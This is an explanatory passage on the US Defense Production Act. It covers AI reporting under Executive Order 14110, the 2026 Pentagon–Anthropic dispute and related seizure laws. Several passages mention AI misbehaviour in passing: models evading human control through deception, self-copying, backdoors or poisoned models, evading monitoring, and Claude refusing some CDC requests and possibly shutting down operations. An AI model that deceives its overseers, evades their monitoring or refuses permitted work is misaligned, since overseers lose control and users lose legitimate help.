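Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five or six years and sometimes for a few months. It let the powers lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. Since then it has passed only short extensions. The first ran to 30 January 2026, the next to 30 September, and the current one ends on 11 December 2026.

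If the Act lapses again, the government will not be able to issue new orders under Title I or offer new finance under Title III, although the Pentagon can still give priority ratings to some of its own orders under the Selective Service Act. The limits in section 104, the protection from lawsuits, the section on voluntary agreements and the government's power to review foreign investments do not expire.

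A longer renewal, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, is before the House of Representatives. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on 15 April 2026. The bill would extend the DPA until September 2031 and limit some uses of Title I to national emergencies declared by the president, declared natural disasters, and public health emergencies.

The Congressional Research Service describes this as a condition on the whole priority power, but the wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) supports a narrower reading. The condition appears in section 101(b), beside the two scarcity findings, and that subsection restricts only control of the civilian market. If courts read it that way, the Pentagon could keep rating its orders without an emergency, but control of a civilian market would require one and could last no more than a year, with a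 single extension of up to 180 days.

Two smaller edits to Title I could matter more. The president can currently act when an order is "necessary or appropriate", and the bill would delete "or appropriate". It would also delete the words that let energy orders override the rest of the Act. Each change would give opponents of a company like Sable another argument.

The requirement that there be an emergency would restrain a president only slightly. Trump's energy emergency has been in force since January 2025, and Wright cited it in the Sable order. A president can also easily declare another. A company could still argue that an order did nothing to address the declared emergency.

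The bill would also loosen some controls by adding public health to the definition of national defence and no longer requiring an act of Congress for larger purchases and subsidies. But it would abolish the emergency waiver, raise the maximum fine under Title I to $100,000, and bar Title III money from companies in which the president's close family owns 20 per cent or more.

### Should the Act be this broad?

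The main argument for a broad Act is that a country cannot build a missile plant or open a mine in the first weeks of a war, so a government that has to wait for an emergency will act too late. The Justice Department has held since 1982 that the DPA is not an emergency statute for this reason. Supporters can also argue that nobody knows what the next shortage will be. Few people in 1950 would have listed ventilators as defence supplies, and in 2020 some members of Congress complained that Trump was using the Act too slowly.

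Critics argue that "national defense" now excludes little. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the law a general-purpose tool with which presidents of both parties subsidise the industries they favour. Some Republicans made a similar complaint about Biden's clean-energy spending. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Trump administration was steering the act's funds to energy projects that Republicans supported in October 2026, as congressional elections approached. The projects included a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

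Critics of one president's use of the Act often want the next president to keep the power. *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Dodge and Tucker 2026), a brief from the progressive Roosevelt Institute, objects to the Sable order but proposes using the same Act for all kinds of energy. Such support for the power makes a narrower law harder to pass, since each party expects to use it.

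The argument about timing is strong for Title III, where the government pays willing companies and new plants take years to build. It is weaker for compulsory orders, which use existing capacity and can take effect within days, as Sable's did. Congress could require a declared emergency for orders outside military supply with almost no effect on the Pentagon's 300,000 routine orders a year.

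## How did the 2023 executive order apply the Act to AI?

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an order on AI that covered subjects from biological weapons to jobs. In section 4.2 he used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and computers. The section did not require them to build, sell or change anything.

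### Who had to report, and what

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information. Most of the duties fell on companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to do so. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

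A company of this kind had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from intruders
- who owned and who held the model weights, and how it protected them
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws and dangerous abilities, and what it had done about the problems

The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write guidance for red-team tests. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any model tests they had already run involving biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or self-copying.

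Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Because AI companies rent much of their hardware, the government would receive reports from cloud companies as well as developers.

Other paragraphs of section 4.2 dealt with foreigners who rent American computers to train large models. The legal basis for those paragraphs was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks, not the Defense Production Act.

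### What the thresholds measured

Before training a model, a company can't be sure what the model will be able to do, but it knows roughly how much computing it plans to use. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

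An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The number of operations used to train a model measures the total computing work. For computing clusters, the order set a threshold based on speed instead, and covered those that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model for 20 days on a cluster with exactly that top speed. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume the cluster averages 40 per cent of its maximum, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Twenty days is 1,728,000 seconds, which gives:

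1,728,000 × 4 × 10^19 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 operations

The model is below the threshold, but the cluster's owner still has to report the cluster. If training continues, the model will cross the threshold on the 29th day. At full speed, it would have crossed it on the 12th day. A model trained on biological sequences would cross its own threshold after about 42 minutes at the slower speed.

### A power to ask questions

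The order cited the Defense Production Act as a whole. The Commerce Department later specified section 705, which lets officials gather information but, unlike Title I, does not let them direct a company's work. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). But section 4.2 of the order gave officials no power to stop a release, so a company could report that its model had done badly in a safety test and release it the next day.

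Section 705 lets the president judge what information the government needs. In 2003, Congress amended the section to specify that the power includes gathering information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defence (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*).

Commerce therefore had to connect AI developers to the defence industry. It set out its reasoning in the Federal Register (2024):

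1. Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and they will need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors.
2. The government must be ready to make sure these models are available to them, so it needs to know who is developing models and who has the hardware.
3. A model that behaves unpredictably, or that an enemy can disable or manipulate, is hard to use in defence. The government therefore needs test results and details of security.
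4. Adversaries may use such models to develop weapons, so the government needs to know about dangerous abilities in order to decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

The first two steps would fit an ordinary survey of suppliers. The fourth has much less to do with what American industry can supply.

### From the first survey to revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Boak reported that companies had by then committed to certain categories of safety test but did not have to meet a common standard.

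In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that surveys defence suppliers, proposed a rule that would require companies to report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. The rule's definition of "company" included universities and research centres.

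The bureau kept the main numbers but changed some of the details:

| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | The same number, but in a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
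| Network connecting the machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the machines | A single data centre | No such condition |

Dropping the condition on location could have let the bureau cover machines spread over several linked sites. Its definition of training included later fine-tuning, but the rule was unclear on whether a company had to add up separate runs on the same model. The bureau also added a topic that section 4.2 does not list: any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about national security risks.

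The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. The threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the computing used to train "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the rule applied mostly to models that companies had yet to build.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his Executive Order 14409, of 2026, expanded voluntary national security oversight of "covered frontier models" without requiring a licence or advance approval.

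Section 705 did not change, so a later president could issue much the same order. The effect of a lapse in the Defense Production Act is less clear. Section 705 gives the president the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but a note in the Code refers readers to the Act's general expiry clause.

### Was this what Congress had in mind?

Critics said the government was using a power meant for surveys of supply to regulate an industry in peacetime. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, recalls that Republicans called the reporting duties "overreach". A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, traced the order to worries about societal harms such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, and noted that its reporting duties rested on a Cold War defence law. Others objected to the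 design of the proposed rule. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) opposed its use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

The wording of section 705 gives the critics some support. The information has to help the government enforce or administer the Act, and they could argue that most of the reports did not support any order, loan or purchase under the Act. A "study" also suggests a project that ends, while the quarterly reports would have continued for as long as a company kept training large models. The rule would also have created something close to a general law requiring developers to report safety tests, which Congress had not passed.

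Defenders could point to the rest of the text, which lets the president act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and require both reports and "the keeping of such records", which suggests a continuing duty. The 2003 sentence says the power "includes" industry studies, so they are probably an example rather than a limit. The section does not require a war or an emergency. Nicastro notes in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* that Congress has also gradually expanded the Act's definition of national defence.

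They could also cite Commerce's long-running mandatory surveys of defence suppliers, which already asked about companies' employees, finances, research and competitive outlook. Commerce planned to collect the AI reports under the same programme.

The defenders have the better argument on the January 2024 survey and on questions about who is building models and with what hardware. Regular reports depart further from past practice, but the section's wording covers them fairly easily. The critics' case is strongest on safety tests. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is mainly a question about how dangerous a product is. If the government may ask that question to plan countermeasures, it could ask similar questions about almost any dangerous product.

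A company could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, but that argument would have been hard to win. The cost of reporting for 15 large companies is tiny compared with the nearly $50 billion at stake in the eviction case, and the companies could still train and sell what they liked under the rule. The argument would have been stronger if officials had begun using the reports to press companies to withhold models.

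The order lasted 15 months, and no court has decided whether safety test results belong in an industry study, whether officials can require reports indefinitely, or whether they could punish an AI company for refusing to report. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's use of the Act still makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. That became important in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use Title I. Biden's use of the Act is a rather weak precedent, however, because nobody challenged it in court, which is the same reason Judge Pine gave about earlier seizures.

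### Which models would the threshold catch now?

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in training methods. The count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN points out in a forum discussion of the figures, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26.

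So if Biden's order had stayed in force with its original number, Anthropic would not have had to report on most of its new models. In 2024 the bureau expected the number of companies above the thresholds to grow as AI advanced. But better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it was meant for. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 have about the same effect as tripling the amount of computing. If he is right, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations could now be built with about 10^26, right at the threshold.

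The order partly allowed for this by requiring Commerce to update the conditions regularly. Commerce could have lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, for example, but that would also have covered older and weaker models, and Commerce would have had to lower it again as methods improved. The cluster rule would have stayed useful for longer, because a developer that needs fewer operations per model may still want a large cluster to train more models or serve more customers. The government would at least have known where the hardware was.

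OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of ability. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. An operation count can include reinforcement learning but doesn't measure how effective it was.

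Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would rather combine tests of what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new systems AI is doing. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. Such tests would measure the dangers the order addressed more directly, but many can be run only once a model exists, so an operation count would still help officials decide whom to question before training starts. The tests would also require much more access to companies than a quarterly report provides. Section 705 lets officials inspect a company's "premises or property", but no court has decided whether that would allow them to run their own tests on a model.

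## Could the Act force an AI company to supply or change its models?

President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act (DPA) only to collect information from AI companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use Title I, the part of the Act on priority orders and compelled contracts, to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions. It never issued the order, so no court has decided whether the Act would have allowed it. That probably depends on what the order would have required. The Act lets the Pentagon get a service Anthropic already sells ahead of other customers, but it gives much weaker support for forcing the company to train a different model.

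### The argument over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the military had its own versions, called Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the history of the dispute. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude to do nor enforce the policy by technical means.

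In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law does not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

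The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier setting limits beyond those in the law. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Commanders would then have had to wait for the company's permission during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised any such concern.

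Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, defends the Pentagon's view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier of critical military AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. The Pentagon had good reason to worry about this, because Claude was then the only AI model in use for its most sensitive work. "We need them and we need them now," an official says in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

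Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but he said no supplier would have a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might instead invoke the DPA to make it provide its services without the restrictions. A senior defence official told Axios of a larger demand, that Anthropic adapt the model itself to the Pentagon's needs.

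On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government did not follow through on its threat to use the DPA. Judge Lin, writing six months later, mentions the DPA only as something Hegseth had proposed.

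### The supply-chain designation in court

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. Hegseth made two on 3 March, one under a 2010 law on military purchasing and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, review designations under the 2018 law.

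Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth's announcement. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model running on military systems. The government's lawyers then argued instead that the danger was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

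On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this to mean covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on terms in a contract. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin thought this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

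Lin set aside the designation under the 2010 law and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she rejected Anthropic's claim, based partly on the steel seizure case, that Trump had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit sided with the government, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

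Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the opinions. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law requires no bad motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Anthropic might have no way to switch off an installed model, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the military cannot keep using old ones. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions on AI.

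Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate deception because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement between the courts, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. But the wording doesn't explain why the courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive. Katsas's reading is very broad. Every AI company changes its models' behaviour through training, so almost any of them could meet the definition if it disagreed with the Pentagon about what its model should do.

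The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials had already planned to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

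On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

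Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April Amodei discussed the new Mythos model with White House officials, and news reports around that time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. At the end of 2026, one designation was in force, a judge had set aside the other, and the government had not used the DPA to make Anthropic supply anything.

### Existing products and new ones

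Hegseth's threat did not specify exactly what he would have ordered. Rozenshtein, who analysed it the next day, distinguishes between demands for a product the company already supplies and demands for a new one. If the product exists, an order only changes who gets it first or on what terms. To demand a new product, the government has to show that Title I can make a company create something.

James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court who now teaches law at Syracuse University, notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security take the broad view that companies may have to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Title I gives this view some support because it refers to anyone the president finds capable of doing the work. But Baker argues that if Congress had meant this, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law".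 The major questions doctrine would strengthen his argument.

Past practice does little to settle whether the Act could force an AI company to supply or change its models, since General Motors had already chosen to make ventilators before it received its 2020 order. If the Commerce Department sided with the Pentagon, the regulation's exception for things a company does not supply would no longer apply, and the company would have to base its objection on the Act itself.

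### Faster access to the existing service

The Pentagon could give a contract for Claude a priority rating, which would require Anthropic to serve the military before its other customers when computing power was short. Priority ratings are the ordinary use of the Act, and Rozenshtein notes that the government already uses them for software and IT services. Anthropic would have almost no grounds for refusing, apart from the usual exceptions for orders it could not fill in time.

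A rated order would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. The buyer must normally accept the seller's regular terms, so Anthropic's usage policy would still have applied to Claude. The priority that a rated order gives would be more useful in a war that caused a chip shortage. But Anthropic rents most of its computing, so the Pentagon might also need to place rated orders with the cloud companies.

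### The same model without the usage policy

Hegseth most likely meant this demand. The government would say it wants the same Claude, with the same weights and abilities, under a different contract. Its strongest support in the Act is the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. Those conditions could include letting the military use Claude for any lawful purpose.

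Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells. It sells Claude only under a usage policy, so an unrestricted Claude would be a new product. It could also cite the rule on regular terms of sale, since the two disputed restrictions had applied to the military from the start.

Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power may give the government the stronger case. The evidence in Lin's case also helps the government somewhat. The usage policy was purely contractual and did not change the model, which makes it harder to describe Claude without the policy as a different product. Anthropic had also agreed to looser terms for the military than for the public and was willing to drop more restrictions, so its terms were negotiable.

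The government's argument is weakest on the word "allocate", because changing the terms on which one company serves one customer is very different from sharing out scarce metals, as the government did in the Korean War. Baker describes the power's broad wording as the kind executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". If the appeals court in the Sable pipeline case accepts the Justice Department's wide reading of the power, an order against an AI company's usage policy will be easier to defend.

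Even if the Pentagon won, it might not get everything it wanted. An order cancelling the usage policy would change the contract without changing the model, so Claude Gov could still refuse a task because of its training. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners had to work with the agency to solve the problem.

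### A retrained model

To remove such refusals, the government would have to order Anthropic to retrain Claude. Rozenshtein finds an argument for this in the Act's definition of services, which includes the "development" of a critical technology item. Because the president may require companies to accept contracts for services, the government could say that retraining is a service it is ordering, which Anthropic is able to perform.

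Anthropic's objection to retraining a model is much stronger than its objection on the usage policy. A retrained model would have different weights and behave differently, so it looks like a new product that Anthropic has never agreed to make. A defence consultant suggested a related argument to Axios, that the military's version of Claude is custom-built software and not the sort of commercial product whose delivery the Act can speed up. But this argument could also hurt Anthropic, because if the company already trains special versions for the government, another one looks less like a new line of business.

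The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to get courts to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. In the best-known case, the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would weaken the phone's security. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. Apple objected to undermining its own product. In a different case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because it sought "authority that Congress chose not to confer".

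The government would have a stronger position against Anthropic because Congress wrote the DPA to compel companies, whereas the All Writs Act fills gaps in court procedure and does not mention making companies produce anything. Rozenshtein still thinks judges might balk at an order to build something fundamentally at odds with a company's own product. Anthropic would also argue that training expresses its values, a free speech claim that the courts have not settled.

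The Pentagon's own fear that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a new model is another difficulty, because officials could hardly feel safe using one they had forced the company to train. They can test a model before installing it, but Katsas's opinion rests on the view that this risk was serious enough to justify breaking with Anthropic completely.

### Delivery of the model weights

If the Pentagon had its own copy of the weights, its engineers or another company could retrain Claude without Anthropic's help.

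The government could describe this as a compelled contract for goods. The Act's definition of materials is broad enough to cover products and related technical information. Anthropic would be paid and would keep its own copy, so the government could say it was buying the model rather than taking it. It could add that the company has delivered models before. According to the evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic provides each model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and has no access to the model once it is installed.

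Anthropic would reply that letting a customer run a model under contract is different from selling them a copy to keep and alter. It could also cite the exception for things a company makes only for its own use. The government would also have trouble applying the rule against charging more for rated work, because a company that never sells its best model outright has no ordinary price to compare.

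Anthropic's best argument comes from Title II, the requisition power that Congress let lapse in 1953. If Title I could make a company hand over its most valuable asset permanently, the government would hardly have needed Title II. The government could point out that requisition leaves the owner without the property, while Anthropic could keep using the weights. But Anthropic would lose exclusive control over the model, which is a large part of what the weights are worth. Judges would probably see a permanent transfer as much closer to the lapsed requisition power than to an ordinary defence order.

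Models go out of date quickly, so the Pentagon would also have to keep ordering Anthropic to hand over new ones. A court might allow one emergency order but would have more reason to hesitate over an ongoing claim to every model the company develops.

Bullock expects that Anthropic would comply with an order under protest, because wilful disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. That would work reasonably well for an order about contract terms, which a judge could later reverse. How the company challenged the order would matter most if the government demanded the model weights, because the company would need the judge to act before it delivered them.

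### A risk and a necessity

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile. To designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he had to find that its products endangered military systems, while an order under Title I would have required a finding that they were necessary or appropriate for national defence. Rozenshtein noticed the contradiction at once, and Lin later treated it as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

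The government's best reply is that a supplier becomes more dangerous as the military depends more on it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail. On this view, the Pentagon could need Claude in February and still want to stop using it by the autumn. Trump's announcement partly fits this view, since he threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

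That reply would justify a short order to keep Claude running until a replacement was ready. It is a poor justification for an order to supply new models for years, because that would deepen the dependence the Pentagon says it fears. The government would also have to explain why it needed a product it had spent months removing. It could cite the agencies that want Mythos, or argue, as it did over the Sable pipeline, that courts cannot review the president's judgement of what defence requires.

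### Threats without orders

Baker observes that the government can sometimes get what it wants from a company by having a power, without using it. In February, Rozenshtein thought this might be the point of Hegseth's threat. Hegseth did not need to win in court if Anthropic believed he might, because uncertainty about the law could itself put pressure on the company.

The threat did not work on Anthropic, which refused two days later. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work, but the reports do not show that the DPA played any part. Baker's point fits the 1952 steel dispute better. The steel companies stopped making concessions once the government could no longer impose a pay rise on them. The pay rise had been an immediate threat and would have cost them a lot of money. Anthropic, by contrast, was prepared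 to lose the military's business and had reasonable arguments to take to a judge.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, resigned on 12 November 2026 amid a personal scandal and returned 11 days later. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the DPA as leverage to get the board to take him back. Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* (2026) says the Post relied on three anonymous people familiar with the talks. A Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened" (Cook, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, 2026).

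The Act does not let a president choose a company's managers. But an administration official told the Post that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which might reduce the company's profits. This pressure would differ from the threat against Anthropic because officials would be using a fairly ordinary power, priority for military orders, to get something the Act does not cover.

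Even if the Post's account is right, it is weak evidence that the tactic works. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not see the talks as a threat. Trump had also contacted the board himself and said he had "convinced them", and cabinet members lobbied for Huang's return over the same weekend, so the board was under plenty of other pressure. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the Act does not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts. He thought export controls would pressure the company more effectively.

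## Which other US laws could be used to take over or stop an AI company?

Congress let the requisition title of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapse in 1953 but left several other seizure laws in force. Most come from wartime statutes about factories and telephone lines. Other laws let officials stop a company from selling, sharing or publishing something. None of these laws mentions AI models, and none clearly lets a president halt a training run inside the United States.

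### Laws that still allow a takeover

| Law | When the president may act | What the government may do | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816) | At any time, once a company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory military order | Take and run any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that company | Advance notice to Congress for orders above $25 million; fair rental |
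| 10 U.S.C. 4882 (formerly 2538) | In war or when war is imminent, once a company refuses an order | Take a plant that makes, or could readily make, arms or necessary military supplies | Fair rental |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606), on wire communications | After proclaiming a state or threat of war | Close a facility, remove its equipment, or put it under government control | Just compensation for use or control; ends within six months of the war or threat |

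Section 18 is the easiest to trigger because it needs neither a war nor a declared emergency. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, a takeover would go like this:

1. The president decides that the armed forces need prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for them.
2. An agency places an order with a company that can produce them, and tells the company that the order comes under this section.
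3. The company must give the order whatever precedence the president sets. It can't hold out over the price, because the government can settle what it owes later.
4. If the company refuses or fails, the president may take immediate possession of its facilities and run them to produce what the government needs.

Wilful refusal is also a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison. The section has no expiry date, so it would stay in force if the DPA lapsed. In January 1991, when the DPA had lapsed and the Gulf War was about a week away, President George H. W. Bush gave his department heads the power to place these orders.

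Section 18 refers to "articles" and, unlike the DPA, does not name services, so it is a poor fit for an AI model that customers use over the internet. The Pentagon would have a stronger case if it ordered a copy of the model weights, but those might not count as articles either. In 2015 a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* that "articles" in a trade law meant material things and did not include digital models of teeth sent over the internet. The government could answer that section 18 is a different law and that weights delivered on a drive are material things.

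A data centre is more clearly a "facility", but the president may take only the facilities of the company that refused the order. Anthropic rents most of its computing. Google and Meta own many of their data centres, so the president could take more from them under this law.

The notice rule could also delay an order. If the order is above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days of continuous session. The section lets either house block the order during that time, although the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against one-house vetoes probably voids that power. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies had ceilings of $200 million each, so an order of that size would have to wait. An order with no agreed price might not have to wait, because nobody could yet tell whether it exceeded $25 million.

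Congress renumbered the second law in the table, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, in 2022. It requires no notice to Congress, and it does not define "war" or "imminent", so a president could have tried to use it during the 2026 fighting with Iran. But it applies to plants equipped to "manufacture" supplies, which describes a chip factory much better than an AI company. A similar wartime power, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, covers factories that build ships or war material for the Navy.

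A company can keep its property under all three of these supply laws by filling the order under protest. The laws exist to get things made, so officials could not use them simply to close a data centre. But the company's own training there would stop if the Army took the machines for military work.

Section 706, by contrast, lets the president act without first placing an order. Congress extended it to wire communications in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. According to a committee report in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set, the government's similar powers from the First World War were no longer in force. The U.S. Code lets the president use Section 706 on radio stations in a national emergency, but on wire facilities only when there is a proclaimed war or threat of war.

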